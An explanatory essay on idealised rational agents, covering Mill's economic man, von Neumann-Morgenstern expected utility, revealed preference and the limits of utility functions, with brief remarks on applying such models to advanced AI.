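# Economic man and the utility maximiser: what idealised agents predict about people and about advanced AI

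## What is an idealised rational agent?

Economic man, or *homo economicus*, is a simplified person economists use to predict prices, wages or the effects of a tax. He knows what he wants, ranks his options, and takes the one he ranks highest. No real person fits this description, but economists have relied on it since the nineteenth century because real people have too many motives to reason about at once, and because the simplification predicts fairly well in some settings, especially large financial markets. Since the late 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have used a similar idealisation, the maximiser of expected utility, to guess how very capable AI systems would behave. In both fields, the usefulness of the simplification depends on whether what it leaves out would have changed the prediction.

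There are several versions of economic man. Morgan (2009), in *Economic Man as Model Man*, describes a character of "ever-changing aspect", though many economists take him to be the same man from Adam Smith to the present. This causes much confusion, so it helps to separate the versions. The first question, though, is what kind of simplification he is.

### Leaving things out and assuming false things

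Modellers can simplify by leaving something out, which philosophers call abstraction. A mechanical model of the solar system gives each planet's position over time and omits its colour and chemistry, yet everything in the model may be true. Modellers can also simplify by assuming something they know to be false, which is idealisation in the strict sense. To work out how an object slides across an ice rink, a physicist may assume that the ice has no friction, when in fact it has a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* (2025), which gives both examples, adds that many models do both. The solar-system model, for example, also treats the planets as perfect spheres.

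An idealisation is an assumption that scientists make knowing it is false. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, distinguishes it from an error, a lie and a hypothesis. Scientists drop a hypothesis when they find it false, but a physicist who treats ice as frictionless knows from the start that it has friction. She sets the friction to zero to study one factor without interference from the rest, just as an experimenter seals a chamber. Scientists can mean different things by an idealisation. In Mäki's example, an economist assumes that a country has no exports or imports. He may mean that trade is too small to matter for his purpose, or that his results hold only for countries that trade very little. He may only want easier mathematics, or he may intend to put trade back in a later version of the model, which philosophers call de-idealisation. Each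 of these claims could be true even though "exports are zero" is false of the country he is studying.

Omission is harder to separate from falsehood in models of people than in models of planets. "People want wealth" is true but partial. Using it alone to predict what someone will do assumes that every other motive has zero strength, which is false of nearly everyone. Mäki reads the classic economic theory of motivation this way. "Idealisation" therefore commonly covers both omission and false assumption when the subject is economic man, and the arguments about him are mostly about whether assuming zero strength for his other motives does any harm.

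### Three agents with one name

The oldest version of the idealised agent pursues wealth. In an 1836 essay, John Stuart Mill confined political economy to people's pursuit of wealth, checked by their dislike of work and their taste for present luxuries. His early critics attacked him for inventing a man who cared only about money, which Persky (1995), in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, considers unfair to Mill's richer psychology. The next version pursues his own good, whatever that consists of. The economist William Stanley Jevons, writing in 1871, assumed that consumers maximise their own happiness, and such a person will turn down a better-paid job for a more pleasant one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), economists in the twentieth century removed happiness as well and required only that an agent rank his options consistently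 and choose the highest-ranked one available. This definition leaves open what he wants and for whose sake.

Suppose a woman gives £50 to a food bank anonymously. A pure seeker of wealth would never do this, because it leaves her £50 poorer. A self-interested agent might, if she valued the pleasure of giving more than anything else the £50 could buy, but not if she knew that giving would make her less happy. A merely consistent agent could make the gift in either case. It shows that she ranks "the food bank has the £50" above "I have the £50", which is not inconsistent. Only a pattern across several choices could show that she is inconsistent. For example, she might prefer giving to the food bank over keeping the money, keeping the money over giving to a hospice, and giving to the hospice over giving to the food bank.

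In *Altruism and morality*, Hodgson (2025) recounts that the economist Herbert Gintis helped to collect evidence that people do not simply maximise their monetary payoffs, but continued to defend utility maximisation. Gintis saw no conflict, because a preference can be about other people.

Hodgson thinks the escape is too easy. If someone picks an option worth $4 over one worth $5, an economist can always suppose that the $4 option had some other attraction. If a diner orders steak one day and fish the next, the economist can suppose that she saw an alarming report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson argues that because nobody observes utility directly, no behaviour could show that a person is failing to maximise it. He probably overstates this a little, since an economist who fixes in advance what counts as the same option can be proved wrong by behaviour, as the Allais case below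 shows. But his complaint does identify a limitation of the third version, which survives evidence about motives because it makes no claim about them.

Evidence in favour of economic man needs the same care. Martin (2026), in *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules*, imagines shopping for tins to give to a food bank and choosing the cheapest. He could pay a dollar for a 99-cent tin but doesn't. Judged by the purchase alone, he looks like a miser. In 1910 the economist Philip Wicksteed called this "non-tuism", meaning that one ignores the interests of the person one is trading with, while possibly caring a great deal about everybody else. Supply-and-demand models require only non-tuism, so a correct prediction of a market price does not show that the buyers were selfish.

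### From preferences to numbers

Economists use "prefer" in a technical sense, to mean ranking one option above another, but they disagree about what a ranking is. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that it is a judgement in the agent's mind that takes into account everything she cares about. The rival view, revealed preference, holds that a ranking is only a pattern in the agent's choices. Hausman calls that view untenable, but it still has defenders, at least for empirical economics.

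A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order of the numbers matters, the function is called ordinal. Ordinal functions can't be used to judge gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble has an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

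We can measure the distance between outcomes, which a ranking leaves out, by asking about lotteries. The encyclopedia's traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The scale is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would serve equally well. This also means that we can't compare one person's utilities with another's, since two travellers with identical numbers may differ greatly in how much they care where they go.

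Now for a bet. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its average value in money is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3, which sounds like a bet worth taking. But suppose that £4 is all the gambler has and that it is her bus fare home. Put losing it at 0 and winning £10 at 1. Refusing the bet comes somewhere in between, say at 0.6, which means that she would want a 60% chance of winning before the bet was as good as keeping her fare. Then:

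Expected utility of betting = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Expected utility of refusing = 0.6

She maximises expected utility by refusing. Someone to whom every pound mattered equally would assign refusal a utility of 4/14, or about 0.29, and take the bet. The same calculation works when there are more ways the world might turn out. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities it would bring in each case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. Where nobody knows the objective chances, the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief.

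### The four axioms

Most people have no such numbers in their heads, but in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the numbers can be recovered from an agent's preferences between lotteries if those preferences meet four conditions.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is far from obvious that anyone must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who violates it can be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that leaves her certainly worse off.

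Continuity requires that if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This rules out stakes so high that no odds could compensate for them. The encyclopedia notes that the many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would still cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

Under independence, the part that two gambles share should not affect which one she prefers. If she prefers A to B, she should also prefer "A with some probability, otherwise C" to "B with the same probability, otherwise C", whatever C is.

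Real people do break the rules here. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. The safe option pays $2,400 whichever ticket it is. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the safe option. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is cancelled in both options, one pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and the other pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many people then prefer the $2,500 option. The cancelled prize was the same in both options, so under independence nobody should switch. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 34 times the utility of $2,400 is greater than 33 times the utility of $2,500 plus the utility of nothing, and the second implies that it is smaller.

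So the consistent agent is not an empty idea, provided the outcomes are only sums of money. A defender can reply that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". This makes the choices consistent again, but it also brings back Hodgson's complaint.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of scale. This result is called a representation theorem.

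The traveller's case shows roughly why it works. By continuity, every destination is as good to her as some lottery between the best and worst destinations, and the chance of the best one in that lottery is the destination's utility. For example, one lottery gives her an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with its equivalent, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, without making the lottery better or worse. She then has a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and 3/8 is the expected utility of the original lottery. Any lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best destination and otherwise the worst, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best.

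The theorem does not show that any actual person or machine satisfies the four axioms. It also does not restrict what the agent wants. A miser and a saint can both satisfy the axioms, and so can someone with an arbitrary goal, such as owning as many teaspoons as possible.

### Calculating, and behaving as if

The proof does not require the agent to do any arithmetic. Bales distinguishes two claims about a future AI system. The stronger claim is that it contains a utility function and a set of probabilities, computes the expected utility of each available act and performs the act with the highest. The weaker claim is only that it acts as if it did this, whatever happens inside it. He argues that the weaker claim is enough for predicting behaviour.

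Economists have long relied on the weaker claim. When surveys suggested that businesses do not try to maximise their returns, Milton Friedman answered in 1953 that the theory requires only that firms behave as if they did. Gintis and Dirk Helbing denied that a rational agent must be "trying" to maximise anything. On this reading, the model can apply even to organisms that do not multiply utilities by probabilities. Hodgson cites an economist who would apply it to everything from bacteria to bears.

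An as-if model is weakest when circumstances change. Two donors may have identical records of giving even though one gives out of duty and the other for the warm glow. A single utility function fits both records. If a new charity offers the same glow for a tenth of the price, only the second donor moves her money. An economist who knows only that a utility function fits their past behaviour cannot tell which donor is which, and Hodgson argues that anyone designing a policy needs to know that.

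On frictionless ice, a sliding puck keeps its speed for ever. On real ice it still has nearly all of its speed a moment later, so the simplified model gets that prediction almost right. But "for ever" is wrong however slight the friction, because any friction will stop the puck in the end. Some of a model's predictions become gradually less accurate as the missing factor is added back, while others fail as soon as any of it is present. Economic man has only one motive or a few, whereas real people also care about fairness, duty, custom and each other, and an AI system may have several goals. The general problem is to work out which predictions still hold when those motives are added.

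## Why did Mill treat people as wanting only wealth?

John Stuart Mill thought economists could deal with people's many motives by working out what each motive would make them do on its own, and then adding up the results. He explained this in "On the Definition of Political Economy", using the name for economics at the time. He drafted the essay in about 1830, published it in a review in 1836 and reprinted it in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844). Economists argued over one passage in the essay for the rest of the century.

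### What Mill's economic man wants

Mill needed the dislike of work and the taste for present luxuries to counter the desire for wealth. Someone who wanted only wealth would have no reason to stop work in the evening, or ever to spend what he earned. "Wealth" here means everything useful or agreeable that people cannot get in unlimited amounts without labour, not only money.

Mill included the two counter-motives because he thought they always accompany the pursuit of wealth, whereas other motives conflict with it only occasionally. This distinction is hard to maintain. A parent's concern for her children affects most of her decisions about working and saving, so by Mill's own test the theory should arguably include it.

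Mill did not believe that anyone wants only wealth. No political economist, he wrote, "was ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". He compared this definition of man to Euclid's definition of a line, which has length but no breadth. Geometry is useful even though nobody can draw such a line. Mill wished economists would print their definition at the front of their books, as Euclid did with his, so that they would be less likely to forget that it was an assumption.

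### The argument for studying one motive at a time

Hardly anything people do has a single cause. Mill doubted that the desire for wealth was the only influence on any action in a man's life. A chemist can change one cause while holding the others fixed, but students of society rarely can. To test by experiment whether trade restrictions make a country richer, they would need two countries that differed only in trade policy. In *A System of Logic* (1843), his book on scientific method, Mill argued that no such pair could exist even in principle. A country's trade policy results from its situation, opinions and habits, so two countries alike in everything else would have the same policy too.

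Mill argued that the causes themselves are easier to study, because they are human desires and the circumstances that prompt them. We can observe desires in other people and above all in ourselves. Once we know what someone wants and their situation, we can work out what they would do if nothing else influenced them. Astronomers studied the planets in much the same way. An orbit results from the pull towards the sun and the motion that would otherwise carry the planet off in a straight line, and astronomers had to know the law of each before they could explain the orbit.

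The economist first works out how people would behave if they pursued wealth, held back only by the two permanent counter-motives. He then corrects for any other motives in the particular case and compares the result with what people actually did.

Mill called this the *a priori* method, by which he meant reasoning from a general assumption that itself rests on experience. His example is whether an absolute king will govern for his subjects' good. One person might answer by studying the history of actual kings. Another might consider how people have behaved in all sorts of situations and conclude, even if no absolute king had ever lived, that one would misuse his power. Both rely on experience, but the second person draws on a wider range of it.

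The weak point is the claim that we can learn how each motive works alone. If wealth is never anyone's only motive, nobody has ever observed, in himself or anyone else, how a person behaves when it is. Mill has to assume that we can work out how people would behave without their other motives. That is easy enough when a merchant is choosing between two buyers for his wheat, but much harder when someone is choosing a career.

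### The limits he set

Mill restricted the method to those parts of life in which wealth is the main and acknowledged aim. The economist treats that aim as if it were the only one, and Mill thought no equally simple assumption was closer to the truth. He didn't claim this for other parts of life, so choices that the desire for wealth explains poorly, such as whom to marry, don't count against his essay.

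Even in business, particular cases involve what Mill called "disturbing causes", circumstances that the general theory leaves out. Some, such as a toll that makes one market expensive to reach, work through the desire for wealth but are too local for a general theory. An economist can add these when it is worth the trouble. Others, such as affection or a sense of duty, come from a different part of human nature and belong to other sciences. Mill warned that an economist who has studied only economics will fail when he applies his theory to cases that involve these.

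Mill compared disturbing causes, the ones economists leave out, with friction. People may at first allow for friction by guesswork, but in time they learn its laws and can calculate it. He expected the same of many disturbing causes. He also disliked calling them exceptions. The law that heavy bodies tend to fall still applies to a rising balloon, and the air that holds the balloon up also slows every falling stone. Similarly, a motive strong enough to make one man refuse a profitable bargain probably makes others bargain a little less hard.

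In a few cases, Mill thought the correction was important enough for economists to include in the theory itself, and he gave population as his example. Wages depend partly on how many people are looking for work, and Thomas Malthus had argued that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. People do not generally have children to get rich, so a theory of wages based only on the desire for wealth would miss one of the main influences on wages.

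Mill also insisted on observation, because an economist can reason correctly and still overlook a cause, and checking his reasoning won't reveal it. Often only a failed prediction will alert him, and Mill thought the missing cause might even be the most important one. He added that an economist who is puzzled by anything in the present state of his country's trade or industry is not yet fit to give advice about it.

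### A worker choosing between two wages

When an economist has shown that a labourer could obviously get higher wages by acting in a certain way, Mill observed, he concludes as a matter of course that the labourer will do it. Take a weaver who earns 12 shillings a week in his village. A factory in a town forty miles away offers him 16 shillings for longer hours, and food and rent cost the same in both places. If he would want 1 shilling a week to make up for the longer hours, then his weekly gain from moving is:

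16 − 12 − 1 = 3 shillings

The theory predicts that he will go. It accounts for the shilling for the longer hours, because dislike of work is one of the two motives that it sets against the desire for wealth.

But he also wants to stay near his parents and friends. This is a disturbing cause, and the economist has to learn its strength from somewhere else. Perhaps villagers with similar ties have generally moved only when work elsewhere left them at least 4 shillings better off. The corrected sum is:

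16 − 12 − 1 − 4 = −1 shilling

So he stays, though on Mill's view the higher wage still attracts him as much as before, just as gravity still acts on the balloon. If the factory raises its offer to 18 shillings, the sum comes to +1 and he goes.

The uncorrected theory was wrong about this man, but it may still be useful for a large number of workers. Suppose a hundred weavers have ties to the village worth between nothing and 10 shillings a week, spread evenly. A gain of 3 shillings will move about thirty of them, and a gain of 5 shillings about fifty. The wealth-only theory wrongly predicts that all hundred will go in both cases, but someone who used it only to predict that a higher wage will draw more weavers to the town would be right. Mill thought most mistakes in applying economics came from predicting a result when economists were entitled only to predict a tendency.

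The figure of 4 shillings must come from evidence other than the weaver's refusal. An economist who waits for him to refuse, and then says his attachment must have been worth more than 3 shillings, can never be proved wrong. Hodgson makes the same complaint about utility maximisation. Mill could answer that disturbing causes have laws of their own, from which an economist can work out the size of the disturbance in advance. That answer works only where somebody has found those laws.

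### Forces that add up and chemicals that don't

The sum also assumes that the weaver's attachment is worth 4 shillings whatever the factory offers him. Mill knew that causes do not always combine this way. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, he illustrates the simple case with two forces acting on a body, one driving it north and the other east. The body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other, so each has its full effect. He thought causes could have their full effect even when they cancel out. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, although the stream and the drain are each doing what they would have done alone.

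In a footnote he admits he ignored the fact that the drain runs more slowly as the water gets lower. He was sure this did not affect the principle. But it means the amount the drain removes depends on the amount the stream has supplied, so even his example is not quite a case of two independent causes.

Chemistry is different because hydrogen and oxygen make water, which has the properties of neither, and chemists could not have predicted those properties from studying the gases separately. A single cause can also produce a different kind of effect as it gets stronger. In Mill's example, a certain amount of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it.

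The method of the 1836 essay works only if motives combine as forces do, so that one motive's effect on behaviour stays the same when another gets stronger or weaker. We can call this condition separability. The weaver's love of home, for example, must have the same effect on his choice whether the wage on offer is 16 shillings or 30. If a very large offer made him feel that leaving meant selling his family, his attachment would grow with the wage, and adding the separate effects of the two motives would give the wrong answer. Some modern evidence suggests that payments do interfere with other motives.

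Mill thought that social causes combine the way mechanical forces do. He argued that people, unlike hydrogen and oxygen, do not turn into a different substance when they come together. They keep the nature they had as individuals, and everything that happens in society must follow from it. In *A System of Logic*, he therefore concluded that the effect of any set of social circumstances "amounts precisely to the sum" of their separate effects.

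At most, this argument shows that a crowd gets all its properties from its members. Mill also needs two motives within one person to add up, and the argument doesn't show that they do. The weaver's love of home and his wish for money could alter each other in his mind even if joining a crowd changed nothing about him. Mill only predicts, without giving evidence, that in the mind too, laws that hold in simple combinations of circumstances will hold in complicated ones.

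Mill also acknowledged that people could calculate little about society, even if the effects of social causes add up. He pointed out that scientists could not calculate exactly how three bodies attract one another, and a society contains thousands of tendencies acting at once. Anything that changes one part of a society affects every other part, so the same cause never has exactly the same effect in two countries. He concluded that economists can establish the direction of a cause's effect but seldom its size, and that they should confine themselves to facts that depend mainly on a few causes. He thought this knowledge was insufficient for prediction but still valuable to a government deciding what to do.

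### When custom set the price

Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) contains an example of the wealth assumption failing in business, where it should work best. If customers want to pay as little as possible and can go elsewhere, a shopkeeper who charges one customer more than another should lose the customer who is charged more. In a chapter called "Of Competition, and Custom", Mill reported that this often did not happen. *J.S. Mill and the Universality of the "Desire of Wealth"* (Gillig, 2017) collects his cases. Wholesale buyers examined every price, as the theory predicts. But retail prices varied between customers according to personal relations, and outside the large cities shopkeepers mostly charged customary prices, adjusted somewhat for what they and their customers thought fair. Custom also governed professional fees and, until the 1850s, the price of books. In later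 editions Mill added that most British workers would earn less if their employers took full advantage of competition.

An economist could try to treat custom as friction. This would be reasonable for wholesale trade, where custom has little effect. But Mill thought that in small-town shops competition acted, if at all, as an "occasional disturbing influence". If custom normally fixes the price, an economist who starts from the desire for wealth and then corrects for custom will get most of his answer from the correction. The wealth-seeking model is then a poor place to start, even if he can eventually reach the right answer from it. Mill had warned in 1836 of this situation, in which an economist learns from a failed prediction that he left out the main cause.

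Mill still thought that economists could find laws for rents, profits, wages and prices so far as competition determines them, and that economics had no other basis for claiming to be a science. Gillig regards this as a significant change, because competition is more than a motive. It requires a legal system that lets people ask whatever price they can get for their labour and land, and people who bother to do so. Mill's small-town shoppers were legally free to look for a better price, but mostly did not.

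### Did he think everyone wants wealth?

The historians Abraham Hirsch and Neil De Marchi hold that Mill took the desire for wealth to be a law of human nature that is true everywhere, though other causes may hide its effects, while Samuel Hollander and Sandra Peart hold that he took it to be a generalisation about the Britain and America of his own day. Gillig argues that Mill changed his mind and that each pair of historians relies on different texts. Hirsch and De Marchi use the 1836 essay, where Mill says that everyone can find the relevant desires by looking within himself. Hollander and Peart mostly use later work, such as *A System of Logic*, where Mill complained that English economists took for granted an intensity of competition that existed only in Britain and the United States. He said they had seldom learned that a shopkeeper might care more about his ease or his vanity than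 about his takings.

Gillig is probably right that Mill became more cautious, but the change looks smaller in the context of the whole chapter. A few pages before his complaint about English economists, Mill reprints the famous passage from the essay at length, including the statement that no equally simple assumption is nearer to the truth. He also writes that on the Continent quite small motives often outweigh the desire for money, which implies that Continental shopkeepers have that desire. Gillig accepts that Mill thought the inclination natural to everyone. So Mill could consistently believe that nearly everybody wants wealth, but that this desire usually outweighs other motives only in some countries. Economic predictions depend on its doing so, and Mill came to doubt that it did outside Britain and the United States.

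He still thought the method would work abroad. He wrote that someone who understood the economy of Yorkshire could work out that of any other place, if they had the sense not to expect the same conclusions from different premises.

### Who created economic man, and who named him?

Mill never used the phrase "economic man". According to *Three routes to Stuart Mill's political economy* (Cruz Hidalgo, 2025), Persky traces it to the Irish economist John Kells Ingram, who used it disapprovingly. But the American economist Francis Amasa Walker had already written of Mill's "economic man" in an 1874 book review, complaining that Mill's later writings brought in motives that Mill's own definition excluded. The Latin version goes back at least to 1878, when the French economist Claudio Jannet wrote that *homo economicus*, like Rousseau's natural man, had never existed. Both names seem to have begun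 with critics. In 1889 the Italian economist Maffeo Pantaleoni adopted the Latin name, without any criticism, for the agent in his own theory.

Mill has a good claim to have created the wealth-seeking version of economic man, at least as an idealisation. Nassau Senior had already told an Oxford audience in 1826 that every person wants as much wealth as possible for as little sacrifice as possible, but he offered this as an evident truth. Mill presented it as a deliberate simplification and explained at length how to correct for it.

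Mill has a much weaker claim to be the forerunner of the later utility maximiser. Cruz Hidalgo thinks he was more its first critic. Mill refused to measure all pleasures and pains on a single scale. He thought people keep doing things out of habit after they stop enjoying them, and that customs and institutions shape what they want. Even so, Cruz Hidalgo accepts that Mill prepared the way for the utility maximiser by putting the individual mind at the centre of economics. In 1871, Jevons replaced Mill's focus on wealth with one on pleasure and pain.

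## Can every further motive be written into a utility function?

Most motives can be written into a utility function. An agent who cares about fairness, duty or her neighbours still has one as long as she can rank all her options consistently. Difficulties arise when some motives take absolute priority over others, when she cannot rank some options, or when her choice between two things depends on what else is on offer. Economists can fit many of these cases into the model by describing the options in more detail, but if they do this too freely, the model no longer predicts anything.

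### From a list of motives to a ranking

Jevons still had particular motives in mind. In the 1860s he wrote that conscience, compassion and religion nearly always influence people but that economics did not pretend to deal with them, much as Mill had left them to other sciences. Francis Edgeworth was blunter in 1881, when he wrote that the first principle of economics is that people are "actuated only by self-interest". He didn't believe this of real people, and thought the man of his own century was mostly "an impure egoist".

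In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen asks why Edgeworth put so much work into the assumption that people are selfish when he thought it was false. Part of the answer is that Edgeworth applied it only to war and trade, where he thought moral feelings had little force. He was also trying to settle the old philosophical question of whether people who each look after themselves would bring about the general good. He showed that, in his model, no group of traders could improve on the result of a competitive market by trading only among themselves. This result about selfish agents holds whether or not any exist. But Sen noticed that Edgeworth, having rejected the idea that people aim at everybody's happiness, assumed that only egoism was left and so overlooked loyalty to family, friends and class.

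Wicksteed assumed only non-tuism between traders and thought their other motives were irrelevant to exchange. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on how impersonal economic relations help others (1910)*, he describes economic relations as machinery by which people serve each other's purposes to achieve their own, whatever those may be. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1906 that the same man could be an economic man, an ethical man and a religious man, and that economists studied only one side of him. Boitani (2026), in *Homo Economicus, Selfishness, Ethics and Economics*, quotes Pareto's reply to people who complained that economics ignored morals, which was that they might as well accuse the theory of chess of ignoring cookery.

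In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses, and he took their ends as given. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to describe choice without referring to the agent's mental states. He proposed that if someone takes x when she could have had y, she never takes y when she could have had x. By the time Gary Becker was applying economics to crime and marriage, economists could include any motive. In his Nobel lecture, Becker (1992) called his approach "a method of analysis, not an assumption about particular motivations", and allowed for people who were selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful or masochistic.

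### Testing for consistency with two shopping trips

The modern form of Samuelson's condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which the economist Hal Varian named in 1982. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, economists infer that she likes A at least as much as B. If B was cheaper, she could have bought B and something more, so they infer that she likes A more than B. These inferences can be linked. If she reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, she indirectly reveals one for A over C.

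If she has revealed, directly or through a chain of choices, that she likes A at least as much as B, the axiom rules out her buying B when A would have cost less.

Suppose tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. The shopper spends £9 each week. She buys one packet of tea and four of coffee in the first week, and four of tea and one of coffee in the second.

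| | Cost of 1 tea and 4 coffee | Cost of 4 tea and 1 coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: tea £1, coffee £2 | £9 (she buys this) | £6 |
| Week 2: tea £2, coffee £1 | £6 | £9 (she buys this) |

Each week she pays £9 for one bundle when she could have bought the other for £6. Her first purchase implies that she strictly prefers the coffee-heavy bundle, and her second implies that she strictly prefers the tea-heavy one. If more tea and coffee is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. She would have passed if she had instead bought five packets of whichever drink was cheaper and two of the other. She would still have spent £9 each week, but the other week's bundle would have cost £12, so her purchases would not have shown which bundle she preferred.

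In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function in which more is better fits all of them. The goods can be anything with a price, and experimenters have applied the test to choices about giving money to a stranger.

The test can be too easy to pass. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income changes, no purchases that use up her budget can violate the axiom. Sen discusses further problems with testing everyday behaviour. People like variety, so a single purchase may be the wrong thing to test, and if enough time passes between two choices, nobody can tell an inconsistency from a change in taste. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory could not be falsified, some who thought it could be but hadn't been, and some who thought it was obviously false.

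### When an extra motive does no harm

Suppose Anna can choose between £6 each for herself and a colleague, and £8 for herself with £2 for him. If she cares only about her own money, she takes the £8. Now suppose that inequality bothers her, and that each pound of difference between them is as bad for her as losing 50p. Her utility is then:

own money − 0.5 × difference

The equal split scores 6. The unequal one scores 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, so she turns it down. If her share of the unequal split rises to £11 and his stays at £2, it scores 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, and she takes it because the extra money outweighs her concern for fairness.

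A utility function doesn't require this formula. If a person can rank a finite number of options completely and transitively, an economist can give each option a number by counting how many others the person ranks below it. This works however many motives went into the ranking, and the motives don't have to add together the way Mill's did. If a payment weakened Anna's sense of fairness, adding up her separate motives would give the wrong answer, but she could still rank every option and would still have a utility function. So the fact that someone has a utility function is not evidence that their motives are separable.

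Completeness and transitivity don't always guarantee a utility function. When quantities vary continuously, they do if the ranking also has no sudden jumps, meaning that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers anything close enough to A to anything close enough to B. For gambles, an expected utility function requires von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

### Absolute priorities

Some people won't give up any amount of one aim for gains in another. For example, a waterworks manager might rank plans by how much lead they leave in the water, and compare costs only when two plans leave exactly the same amount. No saving would make up for even the smallest increase in lead. Economists call this ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

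Her ranking is complete and transitive, so she is consistent. But if lead and money can take any value on a continuous scale, no utility function that assigns ordinary numbers can represent her ranking, a result the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954.

To see why, suppose there were such a function. At each level of lead, compare a plan that costs nothing with one that costs £1 million. The free plan must have the higher number, which leaves a gap between the two. At any lower level of lead, both plans must have higher numbers than both plans at the old level, so the new gap lies entirely above the old one. No two levels' gaps therefore overlap. Each gap, however narrow, contains at least one fraction (a number like 3/7), so there must be a different fraction for every level of lead. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that nobody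 can do this for all the points on a line, and so for all the possible levels of lead. There aren't enough fractions, so the function can't exist.

This matters less in practice. Suppose the manager measures lead in whole micrograms and savings in whole pounds, and no plan can save more than £1 million. She can give a plan 1,000,001 points for every microgram it removes and one point for every pound it saves, so that no possible saving outweighs a microgram of lead. An outright prohibition is even easier to write into a utility function, because it only divides the options into permitted and forbidden.

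Absolute priorities are harder to reconcile with expected utility. If a manager won't accept even the smallest extra chance of lead for any sum of money, she violates the continuity axiom, and no expected utility function fits her choices. Hardly anyone behaves like this. If she did, cost would almost never affect her choice, since two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk.

### Options she cannot rank

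Suppose a doctor has one job offer from a village clinic and another from a research laboratory, and can't say which is better. She needn't be indifferent between them. If she were, an extra £100 a year from the clinic would make her prefer it, but suppose she is still undecided. Then a utility function can't give the two original jobs equal numbers, because the extra £100 would have made her prefer the clinic, and it can't give them unequal numbers, because that would mean she had a preference all along.

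An economist can represent her with several utility functions instead, one for each way she thinks it reasonable to weigh patients against discoveries. She prefers one job to another only if all the functions agree. But people may have to choose before they have finished judging, as Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He distinguishes an optimal choice, which the agent ranks at least as high as every alternative, from a maximal choice, which she ranks below no alternative. Neither of the doctor's jobs is optimal, but both are maximal. In an old story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't work out which is better. Either haystack would have been a maximal choice, but starving was not, because the donkey preferred both haystacks to it.

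This keeps the idea of maximising, but it predicts less, because the doctor may take either job. She can also lose money. She might accept the clinic with the extra £100, swap it for the laboratory, and then swap the laboratory for the clinic without the £100. She never gives up a job for one she ranks lower, yet she ends up £100 a year worse off. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down, but then an economist needs to know her history as well as her options to predict what she will do.

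### The guest and the last apple

Sen imagined a dinner guest who would like an apple but doesn't take the last one in the fruit bowl, because that would be rude. If the bowl held two apples, he would take one. If utility depends only on what he ends up eating, then eating no apple must have a higher utility than eating an apple in the first case and a lower utility in the second.

This is menu dependence, which can arise for several reasons. Hudík (2015), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Stramineus*, discusses a restaurant customer who picks salmon when the menu offers salmon or steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. The frogs' legs suggest a good chef, so the customer now expects a better steak. An economist can easily handle this by treating a steak from a good kitchen and a steak from an uncertain one as different goods. The dinner guest, however, learns nothing about the apple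 from seeing another beside it. The second apple changes only how polite it is to take one.

Who chooses can also matter. In another of Sen's cases, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but won't hurry to take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, so a utility function defined over chairs can't explain why he would accept it but not take it.

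### Choosing against one's own interest

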